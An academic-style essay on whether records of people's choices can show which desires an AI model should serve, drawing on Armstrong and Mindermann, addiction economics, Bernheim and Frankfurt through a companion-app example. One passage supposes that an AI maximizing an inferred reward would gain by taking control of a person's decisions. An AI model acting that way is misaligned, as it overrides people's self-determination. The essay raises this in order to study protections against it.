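Such assumptions also matter in less bizarre cases. A comment on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a short online essay on the same theorem, compares two mistakes that we might attribute to people. One is drinking coffee that they would rather do without. The other is failing to try heroin, since people who try it go on to behave as if they want it. With a suitable account of human error, an observer can fit either story to what people do, but most of us accept the first and reject the second. Economists such as Kőszegi and Rabin have studied which assumptions about error would let choices reveal a mistake, but an observer has to make those assumptions before interpreting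 the choices.

### Appeals to simplicity

Occam's razor, which scientists often use to choose between theories that fit the data equally well, favors the simpler theory. Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether this rule would pick out the right planner and reward function. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it (its Kolmogorov complexity), and they prove that a pair and its negation have nearly the same complexity, because adding two minus signs takes very little code. So if the sensible account is that the person wants the app and pursues it fairly well, the account that the person wants the call but tends to choose against it is almost as simple.

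Even a small difference in program length can matter. The usual way of turning complexity into probability halves the credence for each extra binary digit of program, so a difference of 3 digits would favor the shorter pair by 8 to 1. But which pair is shorter can depend on the programming language, and a planner that looks for the worst action needs no more code than one that looks for the best. The proof assumes a "reasonable" language, in which operations like negation are short to write, but Armstrong and Mindermann say that defining "reasonable" is a long-standing open problem. A language could be rigged to give the sensible pair the shortest program.

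They also prove, again for reasonable languages, that some absurd pairs are among the simplest that fit. In one, the person wants nothing and the planner just reproduces their behavior. In another, the person is perfectly rational and wants only to do whatever they do.

They conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible pair is more complex than these absurd ones, and they argue for this informally. One argument concerns anchoring, the tendency of irrelevant numbers to influence judgments. In an experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods. A sensible account of a person has to include how large this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and the same details for hundreds of other biases. They add that people from different cultures disagree about what is rational, and that thinkers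 have sought a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without success.

A critic can accept all this and still doubt the conjecture. The sensible account may be very complicated and still be the shortest way to generate a person's behavior, much as the laws of physics might fill many pages and still be the shortest description of what happens. A reviewer for the NeurIPS 2018 conference, where the paper appeared, complained that an earlier version relied on a strong assumption about complexity without justifying it. The reviewer later found the authors' explanation convincing and raised the score, but still considered the failure of simplicity the paper's only major new result. If the conjecture is false, simplicity may exclude the absurd pairs, but the negated pair will still be almost as simple as the sensible one.

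A contributor to *reward learning summary*, an online outline of work on this problem, suggested another test, which scores each planner by the average reward it would earn if we picked the reward function at random. Planners that ignore or reverse what a person wants would score badly. This seems a sensible way to break the tie, but anyone who uses it is choosing to assume that people are competent at getting what they want.

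Simplicity helps even less with authority. The sentences "this desire counts" and "this desire does not count" are almost the same length, and a difference of a few words would be an odd basis for deciding how to treat someone. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) raises a similar doubt about policy in general. It finds no serious foundation for the belief that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, and no evident connection between choosing the simpler hypothesis and making a good decision.

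### Is and ought

Armstrong and Mindermann describe their theorem as an instance of the is-ought problem. Hume observed that statements about what is do not entail conclusions about what ought to be without a premise connecting the two. They compare a person's behavior to the "is" and the person's reward function to the "ought".

This comparison is slightly off, because what a person wants is a fact about that person. If the theorem is right, behavior cannot reveal this fact without further assumptions, but other evidence might. In an example from the paper's appendix, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She holds a very strong hand, Bob has been betting as if his is even stronger, and she calls his bet. Perhaps she wants to win money and has worked out that Bob probably has the weaker hand. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, wants to flatter him by losing, and takes his confidence as a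 sign that he will win. In this hand the two desires are opposites, but both lead her to call. If we could read Alice's thinking as a program, we might see that it calculates the odds from the cards and calls when they favor her. We would then conclude that she wants the money, provided that we were sure what each part of the program represented.

Even if we knew Alice's planner and reward function exactly, we would not know whether her wanting the money counts in favor of her getting it. The honoring and denying models differ on this kind of question. The authority argument therefore assumes much less than Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem does, and it would still hold even if the theorem were refuted and we had a complete science of human error.

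The numbered argument also goes beyond Hume's observation that facts never entail an "ought", which leaves open whether enough facts could make one probable. Premises 1 to 3 rule this out for records of behavior, because a record that both models predict equally well does not make either model more probable.

*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2025) applies Hume's point to preference learning. A person who ranks one option above another may be expressing a deep commitment, following a whim, conforming to other people or misunderstanding the options, and the record looks the same each time. Spizzirri concludes that no amount of behavioral data can resolve the ambiguity. But the list combines two problems. Whether somebody misunderstood the options is a factual question, and we might answer it by explaining them better and asking again. Asking again would not show whether we ought to serve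 a sincere, well-informed preference.

Spizzirri has a better argument against designers who assume that people's values take the form of a utility function and use the data only to estimate its numbers. Spizzirri argues that this assumption moves from "is" to "ought" without justifying the step. Welfare economists do something similar when they exclude choices made under conditions such as addiction. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) describes several corrections of this kind and maintains that each one depends on a judgment about human flourishing or authenticity that the preferences do not supply.

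Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "normative assumptions" for premises that observation cannot establish. They hope that a few of these, combined with enough data, would let us work out what a person wants. They point out that people often agree about what others want and how rational others are, so people must already share many such assumptions. A designer who adopted all of them would still need one more, connecting what the person wants to what the assistant ought to do.

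### Denials that predict suffering

Premise 2 seems false of some views people actually hold. For example, the Buddhist critic of the companion app predicts dissatisfaction that someone who honors the desire may not expect.

Choices are a poor test of that prediction. In *Affect, desire and interpretation*, J. R. G. Williams (2023), not the Williams who wrote about Owen Wingrave, imagines two men, Bob and Bob*, who would make the same choices in the same situations. Bob hates almost everything and picks whatever he hates least, while Bob* loves almost everything and picks whatever he loves most. Given a choice between running and watching television, both run. We could not tell from a log of their choices which of them was suffering, so to find out whether the app makes its user miserable, we need evidence about how the user feels.

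Suppose we get that evidence, and the user is miserable. This counts against anyone who predicted contentment. It does not favor either side among those who predicted misery, since someone like Heathwood can treat the misery as a serious harm and still give the desire some weight. Some designers will become more inclined to deny the desire's authority when they learn of the misery, but how much more depends on how closely they already connected misery with a lack of authority.

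The finding about suffering may still settle what the assistant should do, even though it leaves the dispute about authority unresolved. If it puts the harm of an evening at 6 instead of 3, satisfying the desire cannot outweigh that harm even if the desire has full authority, and both designers will keep the assistant silent. If the user turns out to be content and the harm falls to 0.5, helping is best at any credence above 12.5% that the desire has authority, and both will offer the app.

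### Whether the claim is idle

A critic will say that if no choice could reveal whether a desire has authority, we should stop talking about authority. Scientists often drop claims that no observation could test. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives the example of a theory on which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. This theory and Einstein's make the same predictions, so no observation could favor one over the other, and physicists lose nothing by ignoring the angels.

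The essay answers that preferences differ from angels because someone may build an AI to satisfy them. Two accounts of what a person wants can predict exactly the same behavior and still lead to very different results when an AI acts on them. A commenter adds that even angels would matter to an agent that cared about them. Similarly, authority doesn't change the predicted 0.8, but it determines whether offering the app is worth +1 or −3.

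A company also cannot avoid the question by leaving authority out of its models, because at eight o'clock the assistant will either offer the app or not. If engineers train it to offer whatever the person wants most, they are treating the honoring model as true, even if nobody at the company has considered the question. This may be common. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, examined 94 research papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most did not define values and relied heavily on preferences as a stand-in.

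The critic might go further and say that a claim no observation could test is meaningless. That would make "the assistant ought to offer the app" meaningless too, at least when everyone agrees on the facts. A critic who accepts this can say that designers have to choose, and that a credence of 80% in the honoring model really measures commitment. Designers still could not derive that choice from the log.

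### Refusing help without interfering

The model in premise 5 that denies the desire's authority does not imply that the assistant should delete the app, lock the phone at eight or nag. People can deny a desire's authority and still object to locking an adult out.

We can add this to the example by giving the assistant a third option, blocking the app. Suppose blocking wrongs the person and is worth −5 whatever the status of the desire. Neither designer will then consider it, but they will still disagree about whether to offer the app or stay silent, and premise 5 requires only that disagreement.

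The objection is stronger when the person asks for the app. Refusing a direct request is much closer to interfering, and respect for people's decisions about their own evenings may be enough reason to comply, whatever we think of the desire. The argument therefore matters most when the assistant acts on its own initiative, as when it decides what to suggest first or whether to send a reminder. Much of what recommendation systems do is of this kind.

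Designers also have to build the ban on interference into the system themselves. Armstrong and Mindermann consider an AI that maximizes the reward function it has inferred for someone who is not fully rational. The AI would achieve more of that reward if it took control of the person's decisions, because it would avoid the person's mistakes. They note that their formal framework does not yet capture ideas such as mental integrity or self-determination. A rule protecting these would be another normative assumption that records of people's choices would not establish.

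### Charity in interpretation

The philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis argued that we cannot work out what anyone thinks or wants without charity, which means assuming that the person is broadly reasonable by our own standards. Without that assumption, we could explain any action by pairing strange beliefs with strange desires. The theorem about planners is a mathematical version of much the same point. But if charity is unavoidable, we may have been wrong to describe the two models as one psychology with different sentences added. Perhaps we can attribute a desire to someone only if we already see something in favor of satisfying it.

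J. R. G. Williams defends a strong version of this view. He holds that the correct interpretation of a person is the one that makes best sense of how they are disposed to act given their evidence, by giving them the best reasons for what they believe and do. Attributing unreasonable desires to someone therefore counts against an interpretation. Wanting a saucer of mud for its own sake is unreasonable, because saucers of mud have no real value. Williams slightly prefers granary bread to white, and says it would be irrational to prefer it as strongly as he prefers sitting in a warm room to being tortured to death. If two interpretations fit someone's choices equally well, we should favor the one on which their desires are closer to those of an ideally reasonable person.

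This would exclude the second row of the table, in which the person wants the call and perversely does the opposite. It excludes the desire-denying model less easily, because charity applies to the person as a whole and so allows an occasional desire with no merit. In the simple version that Williams sets out, we first look for interpretations that make a person's choices coherent, and use the reasonableness of their desires only to choose among those interpretations. If someone keeps choosing mud over anything else we could offer, the best interpretation may be that they want mud.

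Charitable interpretation also depends on the interpreter's own standards. A designer who thinks that talking to a companion app is a real form of company can easily read the 80 evenings as the choices of someone who wants company and gets it. Another designer, who thinks such a conversation has no value, may use the same method to read the evenings as a habit that doesn't express any desire for the app, or as a clumsy search for relief from loneliness. Both are being charitable, but their readings differ because they disagree about what is worth wanting.

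If Williams is right, though, judgments about value help determine which desires a person has, so it is harder to claim that we could know someone's desires perfectly while knowing nothing about what is valuable. An advocate of the argument can accept this, because those judgments did not come from the log, and premise 4 is only that the log does not favor either model. Charity may even be a good reason to start with a credence above 75%. If the most natural reading of someone's evenings is that they want something worth having, a designer who denies that desire's authority should explain why it is an exception. But the log contributes to this high starting credence only by helping to show which desire the designer has to interpret charitably.

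## Whether choice data can identify mistakes

Few people think an assistant should help someone repeat a mistake. If choice data could show which choices are mistakes, a designer could serve the desires behind the other choices without taking a position on which desires have authority. Economists have tried something similar with cigarettes.

### Two kinds of smoker

In 1988, Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy proposed that people might become addicted as part of a sensible plan. Gruber and Kőszegi (2001), in *Is Addiction “Rational”?*, compare this theory of rational addiction with a rival of their own. In Becker and Murphy's model, each cigarette adds to a stock of past smoking, which fades over time. A larger stock makes the smoker worse off overall but makes the next cigarette more enjoyable. She knows this, and smokes only when the pleasure outweighs the price and the consequences of being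 more addicted later. In each period she maximizes

U₀ + γU₁ + γ²U₂ + …

where U₀ is her utility now, U₁ is her utility in the next period, and γ is the discount factor.

The rival model changes only the way she weighs the future. The smoker now maximizes

U₀ + b(γU₁ + γ²U₂ + …)

where b is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of everything except the present. (Economists usually call it β, the letter that noisy-rationality models use for something else.) On Monday she gives Tuesday and Wednesday almost the same weight, so she may plan to stop smoking on Tuesday. When Tuesday comes it is the present, b no longer reduces its weight, and she smokes. Economists call such a person time-inconsistent. She is "sophisticated" if she expects to abandon her plans and "naive" if she doesn't.

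Both smokers cut down when they learn that cigarettes will cost more in the future. Part of the appeal of smoking now is that it makes later cigarettes more enjoyable, and this matters less to someone who expects to smoke less later. Gruber and Kőszegi tested the prediction using American birth records from 1989 to 1996, which state how much each mother smoked. They found that smoking fell after a state passed a cigarette tax increase but before the increase took effect. This rules out smokers who ignore the future, but it fits both models. Responses to price rises at different distances in the future would in principle reveal b, but the estimated response was only 2.3 times its standard error, too imprecise to break down by month.

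The models imply very different taxes. The rational smoker has already taken the damage to her own health into account, so the tax should cover only the harm she does to others. One widely cited analysis put that harm at about 33 cents a pack, leaving out second-hand smoke and the long-run costs of low birth weight. The time-inconsistent smoker also does herself harm that she does not fully take into account. Gruber and Kőszegi estimate that a pack costs a smoker $30.45 in lost life, based on a value of $6.4 million for a life and an average loss of 6.1 years. They set b at 0.9 per month, which they consider modest, so the smoker neglects a tenth of this cost, or about $3.05.

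The best tax is lower than $3.05 if she is sophisticated, because she already smokes less today to restrain herself later. It is between $0.33 and $2.89 a pack, depending on how fast the stock of past smoking fades and how strongly it drives further smoking. The lowest figure holds only if smokers adjust slowly to a new price. Gruber and Kőszegi found fairly quick adjustment in the data, so they conclude that the tax should be at least about $1 higher than it would be for rational smokers. At the time, state and federal cigarette taxes together averaged 65 cents.

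### Breakfast and eight o'clock

Better data on choices could distinguish these two models, so they are not observationally equivalent. Suppose that γ is 1 and that an evening on the companion app is worth 10 more than the phone call at the time but does some harm the next day. At eight o'clock, the person chooses the app with probability 0.8. With β at 1, the pleasure must exceed the harm, as the person weighs it at that moment, by 1.39. If b is 1, the harm is about 8.6, and the evening leaves the person 1.4 better off overall. If b is 0.7, the person counts only 70% of the harm, which must then be about 12.3, and the evening leaves them 2.3 worse off.

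Suppose the person also chooses at breakfast how to spend the evening. Both the pleasure and the cost are in the future, so b multiplies both. If b is 1, the person still chooses the app 80% of the time. If b is 0.7, the app is worth 0.7 × −2.3, or about −1.6, so the person chooses it only about 17% of the time. A few weeks of breakfast choices would usually be enough to tell which account is right.

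Suppose the person prefers the call when choosing at breakfast but the app when choosing at eight. Someone then has to decide which choice is the mistake. Gruber and Kőszegi measure welfare by long-run preferences, which leave out b. They argue that a smoker voting today on a tax that starts tomorrow would vote according to these preferences. But that vote, much like the breakfast choice, concerns only the future, so it cannot show that choices about the future are the ones to trust.

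The economist Bernheim (2016) points out that the same model allows the opposite reading, in which true happiness comes from living in the moment and people over-intellectualize when they plan ahead. He wonders whether economists who favor the long-run standard are simply successful workaholics who think everyone else should be more like them.

Gruber and Kőszegi have a partial answer. They treat the smoker at different times as a series of selves, and show that a small tax makes every self better off by its own standard. Each self loses almost nothing by smoking slightly less, and gains because later selves will smoke less too. So one can support a small tax without deciding which self is right. The size of the best tax does depend on whose preferences the government counts, and it would be lower if the government respected the present self's wishes as well. The argument also assumes that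 satisfying each self's preferences is good for the smoker.

(Gruber and Sendhil Mullainathan later compared the two models using smokers' reported happiness, which is a different kind of evidence.)

### Inferring a bias along with a preference

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) apply similar reasoning to machine learning in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. Their program uses the path of a simulated person looking for somewhere to eat as its data. In one example, the person ignores a nearby doughnut shop and heads for a vegetarian café, but goes into another branch of the doughnut shop on the way. Someone who simply preferred doughnuts would have gone to the nearer branch. The path makes more sense if the person planned to eat at the café and gave in to temptation when they reached the second doughnut shop. A sophisticated person with the same weakness might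 take a longer route to avoid the doughnuts.

The researchers assign a prior probability to each combination of preferences, beliefs and ways of discounting the future, and the program uses Bayes' rule to update these probabilities on the observed path. It can therefore infer that someone prefers the café even when the record shows them eating only doughnuts. The researchers also showed such examples to people, who likewise explained the choices by systematic departures from the best course of action.

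This improves on assuming that people always choose what they want most, but the researchers have to specify in advance what form the bias might take. They used hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward loses value steeply over the first short delay and more gradually after that. The factor b is a simplified version of this. The person may instead have become hungrier on the way, or may prefer the second branch because a friend works there, but the program cannot infer either explanation unless the researchers included it. If they allowed every possible planner, Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would apply, and the path would fit any preference.

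Even when the form of the bias is right, its assumed size can reverse the conclusion. In the companion-app example, an analyst who sees only the choices made at eight o'clock and sets b at 0.9 concludes that the evening leaves the person 0.4 better off. With b at 0.8, the same choices imply that it leaves them 0.8 worse off. Both values fit the log perfectly. Skalse and Abate's result about mistaken discount factors is a more general version of this problem.

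A correct formula for behavior may also leave it unclear which part is the bias. Bernheim imagines a couple, Norman and Norma, who agree on exactly how people choose. Every option has two scores, and people take the option with the highest first score among those whose second score passes a threshold. Norman thinks the first score measures how much an option stands out and the second how good it is for the person, so people take the most conspicuous option that is good enough. Norma thinks the reverse, that people take the best option that is conspicuous enough. Their daughter Felicity thinks both scores represent preferences, which people struggle to reconcile.

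If the companion app has the highest first score, Norman will suspect that the person opens it because of its bright icon and would be better off with something else. Norma will say that the person chose the best of the options they noticed. More choice data cannot show who is right, because Norman and Norma always predict the same choice. Bernheim allows that people's reports of their own well-being might help, but he expects these reports to correlate with both scores, since attractive options tend to stand out.

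### Choosing which options to have

People also make choices about their own future options, and these might reveal which of their other choices they consider mistakes. Gruber and Kőszegi mention a study in which smokers tore up a dollar bill for every cigarette they smoked above a daily limit. Economists call this a commitment device. The companion-app user could create one by locking the app at breakfast until the next morning. A natural inference is that the user is better off without the app in the evening.

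Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Choices, situations, and happiness*, prove that choices alone cannot support this kind of inference, even if the person is perfectly rational and the observer has unlimited data. They start with a deliberately extreme example. Write u(x | X) for how well off someone is when they choose x from the set of options X, and suppose that

u(death | {death}) > u(cake | {cake, death}) > u(death | {cake, death})

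When both cake and a painful early death are available, this person is better off with cake, so they choose it. But they would be best off if death were unavoidable. An observer might try to discover this by asking whether they would rather have only death available or have both options. The person will ask for both, because that still lets them avoid death, so they are really choosing between cake and death again. Adding more stages doesn't help, because this person is best off when they cannot avoid death, and any choice the observer offers gives them a way to avoid it.

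The general proof starts from the fact that a choice from a set of options shows only which member of that set the person does best to choose. If we add the same number to the utility of every option in one set, the person will make exactly the same choices as before, but if the number is large enough, they will now be better off facing that set than any other. We can do this for any set, whatever the person chooses.

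The problem would disappear under menu independence, the assumption that how well off people are with an option does not depend on what else they could have chosen. Death would then be equally bad with or without cake on the menu, so the first and third terms would be equal and the inequality would be impossible. Economists usually make this assumption, and Kőszegi and Rabin think it is often reasonable. Common sense is enough to dismiss the cake example, but no choice could confirm the assumption, and it looks doubtful when people face temptation. An evening on the phone with a friend that would be pleasant with the app locked may be a strain when the app is one tap away.

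Social situations raise the same difficulty. Kőszegi and Rabin describe someone who always shares money when she can. She would make the same choices whether she is glad to have the opportunity or shares only because she would feel guilty otherwise. In the second case, she would be happier if nobody had given her the option.

Whether someone locks the app is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Someone might be happier if others kept temptation away but never restrict themselves, because doing so would make them feel weak. It is also logically possible for someone to use every commitment device on offer and yet be happier if none existed. Kőszegi and Rabin (2007), in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, compare a person who hates restricting themselves with one who naively expects to resist temptation. Neither sets the lock, and both might be better off without the app. Only the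 naive one is making a mistake, but in simple settings we cannot tell the two apart.

The two economists still think choices can reveal mistakes if we add an assumption about what people want. Suppose a fair coin has just landed heads three times. Someone turns down a bet that pays $120 for heads and $90 for tails and takes one that pays $85 for heads and $120 for tails. The second bet is worth less on average, so they seem to think tails is due. After another run of three heads, they turn down 5 oranges for heads and 5 apples for tails and take 4 apples for heads and 4 oranges for tails. If they expect tails, they are giving up 5 apples to get 4 oranges, so they must like oranges better.

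This inference depends on assuming that the person cares about the money and not about how the coin lands. Kőszegi and Rabin admit that a model of a perfectly rational person who happens to enjoy betting on tails after three heads would predict the same choices. They reject it because it is psychologically odd and gives no guidance about new cases, which seems right. But even their better explanation identifies a mistake only in how the person pursues money or oranges, and they don't consider whether wanting oranges is a reason to have them.

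### Defining welfare by choice

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, instead define welfare in terms of choice itself. On this view, choices deserve respect "because they are choices, not because they reflect something else". One option is better for a person than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. Where choices conflict, the two options remain unranked. If someone will pay $3 for an object in one setting and $5 in another, we can conclude only that it is worth between $3 and $5 to them.

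Cake is then better than death, because the person always chooses cake. But the companion-app log supports much weaker conclusions than it did under preference learning. The person chose the app on some evenings and the call on others, so neither is better for them, even though the estimated gap is 1.39. We could rank both above a language course that the person could have chosen every evening but never did.

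Analysts may exclude some choices before they apply the definition, such as those made by someone who was confused or manipulated. Bernheim and Rangel consider a person who chooses one thing in advance and another when the time comes. Some people would trust the earlier choice because it is free from temptation, while others would trust the later one because the person properly appreciates the reward only then. "Choice patterns alone cannot resolve that controversy," they write, and they prefer to keep both choices and accept the ambiguity.

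This position is consistent, and it avoids the problem of the cake and death by not asking what leaves people happiest, but it does not settle which desires have authority. Someone who denies that a desire has authority can agree that satisfying it increases welfare as Bernheim and Rangel define it, and still ask why an assistant should promote welfare in that sense. The answer that choices deserve respect as choices is a normative assumption. Also, the addict in Parfit's example chooses the drug every morning. Unless someone first excludes those choices, the definition implies that the injection is better for him than anything he turns down to get it.

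### A test for mistakes

Excluding choices fairly requires a test for mistakes. Economists often define a mistake as a choice that goes against the person's true preferences, then infer those preferences from choices that are not mistakes, which is circular. Bernheim avoids this by counting a choice as a mistake only if the person misunderstood the options or their consequences, given the information available, and chooses differently once the misunderstanding is gone.

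In his example, Norma chooses between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She looked inside both earlier, but now misremembers and picks the yellow box because she thinks it contains bananas. Her choice is a mistake if she would pick the red box after looking inside again. Her false belief alone does not make it a mistake, since she may like pears better than apples anyway.

The test can work without a complete theory of how people choose. Bernheim describes research with Ambuehl and Lusardi on pairs of investments such as $10 earning 6% a day, compounded for 15 days, and a promise of $24 in 15 days. The two are worth almost exactly the same, so a person who would pay much less for the first may have misunderstood it. If the person also fails a quiz on compound interest, we have good reason to disregard what they would pay for the first and use what they would pay for the second.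 The researchers used this method to evaluate a lesson on compound interest. The lesson improved people's understanding but did not increase their welfare overall, because they responded to its motivational rhetoric and not to its substance.

Designers could use the same test on a companion app. Suppose a user thinks a person is typing the replies. The designers can explain that software writes them and see whether the user still opens the app. Another user may underestimate how tired the app leaves them, and seeing their own sleep records could correct that. If either user then switches to phoning a friend, their earlier choices were mistakes, and the designers have learned this without deciding which desires carry normative authority.

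But suppose the user understands all this and still opens the app on 80 evenings. Bernheim separates judgments about means, such as Norma's choice of box, from judgments about what matters to people for its own sake. He maintains that economic research has found errors only in judgments about means. In his view, an analyst who thinks Norma likes something too much just has a different opinion about what makes a good life. He defers to her because it is her life and because only she knows how her experiences feel.

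Those are serious reasons, but neither is a finding from choice data. The first concerns what we owe Norma, not what benefits her. The second would not persuade Scanlon, because he does not claim that she misunderstands anything, so a test for misunderstandings cannot show that he is wrong.

Bernheim does accept, based on evidence from neuroscience, that people addicted to drugs make mistakes. In a 2004 paper, he and Rangel cited research on a brain system that learns which cues predict rewards, and argued that addictive drugs make this system exaggerate the connection. He warns that this reasoning does not apply to every case in which people go back on their plans. To extend it to the companion app, a critic would need evidence that something similar happens when the user hears a notification.

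### A rational agent inside the person

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden argue in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016) that some choices may have no correct version. They use "preference purification" to mean working out what someone would have chosen without errors of reasoning, and treating the result as what the person really prefers. In one experiment they discuss, students who chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who were given the mug first and considered selling it back valued it at $7.12. It seems irrational for such a small difference to more than double the price, but this doesn't tell us which price is wrong.

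They then imagine a man called Joe, who chooses between cake and fruit in a cafeteria and takes whichever is at the front of the counter. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows how much he would enjoy the cake and how much healthier the fruit is. Suppose his reasoning does not determine how much enjoyment should count against health. He still feels drawn to whatever is at the front, and he breaks no principle of reasoning if he takes it. In that case even perfect reasoning does not give SuperReasoner a fixed preference, and Joe has no hidden preference for economists to recover.

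Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden conclude that economists who expect to find true preferences behind mistaken choices are picturing a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Psychology explains the shell's errors, but nothing explains how the agent inside comes to have complete and consistent preferences.

This is a strong objection to anyone who needs a full ranking of a person's options. It is weaker against Bernheim, who also regards true preferences as a fiction and suspects that people form overall judgments only when they have to. He can say that Joe is not mistaken in either case, and leave cake and fruit unranked. To say that Norma chose the wrong box, he needs to know only that she likes apples more than pears and that her memory lapsed. We also don't have to suppose that Joe has a complete ranking of snacks. He may have ordinary desires for health, taste and novelty, which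 sometimes clearly favor one snack and sometimes don't.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden accept that there are easy cases, such as customers who pay more than necessary for identical energy. They call the version that leaves other options unranked "rather unhelpful", and a planner who wants advice about everything will agree. The easy cases are easy because nobody disputes that Norma's liking for apples, or the customer's wish to save money, counts in favor of satisfying it.

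### Breaking one's own rules

Sometimes people decide for themselves that they chose badly. The statistician Leonard Savage did this in 1954 about a pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais. He preferred a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. Together these preferences break the axioms of expected utility theory, which Savage had defended as rules of rational choice.

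He then redescribed the gambles as lotteries with 100 numbered tickets. In each pair, 89 tickets paid the same whichever gamble he took, and the choice over the other 11 was the same in both pairs. He changed his second preference and said he had corrected an error. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden see nothing wrong with this, but they doubt that it was the only correct way to become consistent. He could have changed his first preference instead.

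Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, gave other people the chance to do what Savage did. Participants first said which of several rules of consistent choice they wanted their decisions to follow. They then chose between lotteries, and some of their choices broke rules they had selected. When the researchers let them reconsider, many revised their choices to fit the rules.

This is better evidence of mistakes than a log of choices alone, and it does not require us to assume an inner rational agent, because the participants corrected their own choices. We still have to assume that the revised choice deserves more weight than the original, although it is also just a choice, made right after a researcher had pointed out a conflict. That assumption seems reasonable for people who had said in advance that they wanted to follow the rule.

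The rules in such experiments, however, concern how choices fit together, not what is worth choosing. A person who wanted, both at breakfast and at eight, to spend every evening on the app could satisfy all of them, and so could a person who always wanted to phone the friend. In either case, a designer who doubted the desire's authority would have no inconsistency to point to.

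## Reflective reports as evidence

Two people can leave identical logs of 80 app evenings and 20 phone evenings but feel differently about their desire for the app. Asked at a quiet moment, one says she enjoys the app and is glad to have it, while the other says he wishes he could stop wanting it. These statements are reflective reports, in which a person considers one of their own desires and says whether they endorse it. Asking for such reports gives a designer information that the log doesn't contain.

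How much she learns about authority depends on what she already believes. Suppose she starts with a credence of 80% that the desire has authority, and thinks that people disown 60% of the desires that lack authority and 20% of those that have it. The second user's answer lowers her odds from 4:1 to 4:3, or about 57%. That is below the 75% needed to make offering the app worthwhile, so she has the assistant stay silent. A colleague who also starts at 80%, but thinks people disown both kinds of desire equally often, stays at 80% and has the assistant offer the app.

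Doctors can measure how often a blood test misses a disease because a biopsy later shows who had it. To measure the designers' two rates, we would need a sample of desires already sorted by authority. No independent test can sort them, so the rates have to come from an argument about why endorsement matters.

### Desires about desires

The best-known argument starts from Harry Frankfurt's essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have some first-order desire. Sider, in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, defines a person's will as the desire that produces action. Someone who wants a particular desire to be their will has a second-order volition. Frankfurt gives the example of a doctor who has a second-order desire without a second-order volition. The doctor treats addicts and wants to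 crave the drug to understand his patients, but he does not want to take it, so he does not want the craving to become his will.

Frankfurt then imagines an addict who hates his addiction. He craves the drug but also wants not to take it, and he wants to act on the second desire. He takes the drug every time anyway, and Frankfurt thinks the addict can meaningfully say that the force moving him to take it is not his own. Another addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, also takes the drug every time and may feel the same conflict, but he does not care which desire he acts on.

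Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, uses the unwilling addict to argue that a utility function is a poor definition of human values, because it treats each preference as having no internal structure. He also describes an experiment in which researchers offer children a tray of five treats and a tray of two, and explain that they will get the tray they don't point at. Three-year-olds often point at the five and get the two, even though they understand the rule. A learner that saw only the outcomes would infer that they prefer fewer treats. The addict's case is harder, because he gets what his desire moved him to seek.

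Frankfurt was writing about free will and what makes someone a person. A designer who cites Frankfurt's addict as a reason to withhold the app needs the further premise that a desire the person disowns gives no reason to satisfy it, and that satisfying it doesn't benefit them. Heathwood rejects this premise for cases where the drug really appeals to the addict.

Gary Watson raised a more basic objection in 1975. A second-order desire is still a desire, so adding one to the conflict only adds another competing desire. Suppose the second user wishes he didn't want the app because his colleagues sneer at people who use such things. Why should we side with that wish rather than with his desire for the app? We could ask whether he wants to have the wish, but that would be a third-order desire, and the same question would arise about it.

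Frankfurt thought that a decisive commitment could end this regress. He later compared making one to deciding to stop checking a sum. Someone who has done the arithmetic twice and sees no reason to doubt the answer can stop without being arbitrary. This explains how a person can reasonably settle on a view about their own desires. But people who stop checking sums are sometimes wrong, and we can tell because the sum has a right answer whatever they think.

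Watson proposed separating what people want from what they value. In one of his examples, a squash player who has just lost has an urge to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. Even while he feels the urge, he doesn't think there is anything to be said for acting on it. This suggests it would be better to ask the app user whether he thinks these evenings are worth having. His answer could still be false, and someone like Scanlon would treat it as evidence at most.

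Christine Korsgaard gives reflection a larger role in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). People can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it, and she holds that the desire becomes a reason by passing this test. In her view, people apply the test by asking whether the act fits a description under which they value themselves, such as being somebody's friend. On this view, the verdict is the person's decision about what to do, not another urge competing with the desire. An honest reflective report would then come close to settling whether the desire has authority, much as an honest "I promise" comes close to settling whether someone has promised.

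G. A. Cohen replied with the case of a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honor, and who endorses his desire to carry out a killing as sincerely as anyone endorses keeping a promise. Korsgaard accepts that the code binds him in a sense, but thinks that if he reflected far enough, he would come to value humanity in general and give the code up. If she is right, his actual report does not settle what he has most reason to do. We would need to know what he would say after reflecting further.

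### What a better-informed self would want

Peter Railton developed a theory of this kind in 1986. His example is Lonnie, a traveler who feels wretched in a foreign country and longs for a glass of milk, partly because it reminds him of home. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated, that milk would be hard on his stomach, or that clear fluids would help. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who has Lonnie's character but knows everything relevant about his body and circumstances and makes no errors of reasoning. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, and Railton thinks this makes clear fluids good for Lonnie.

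Railton asks what a fully informed version of a person would want their actual self to want, since the two may need different things. A fully informed version of the app user might not need practice conversations, but could still want the actual user to have them.

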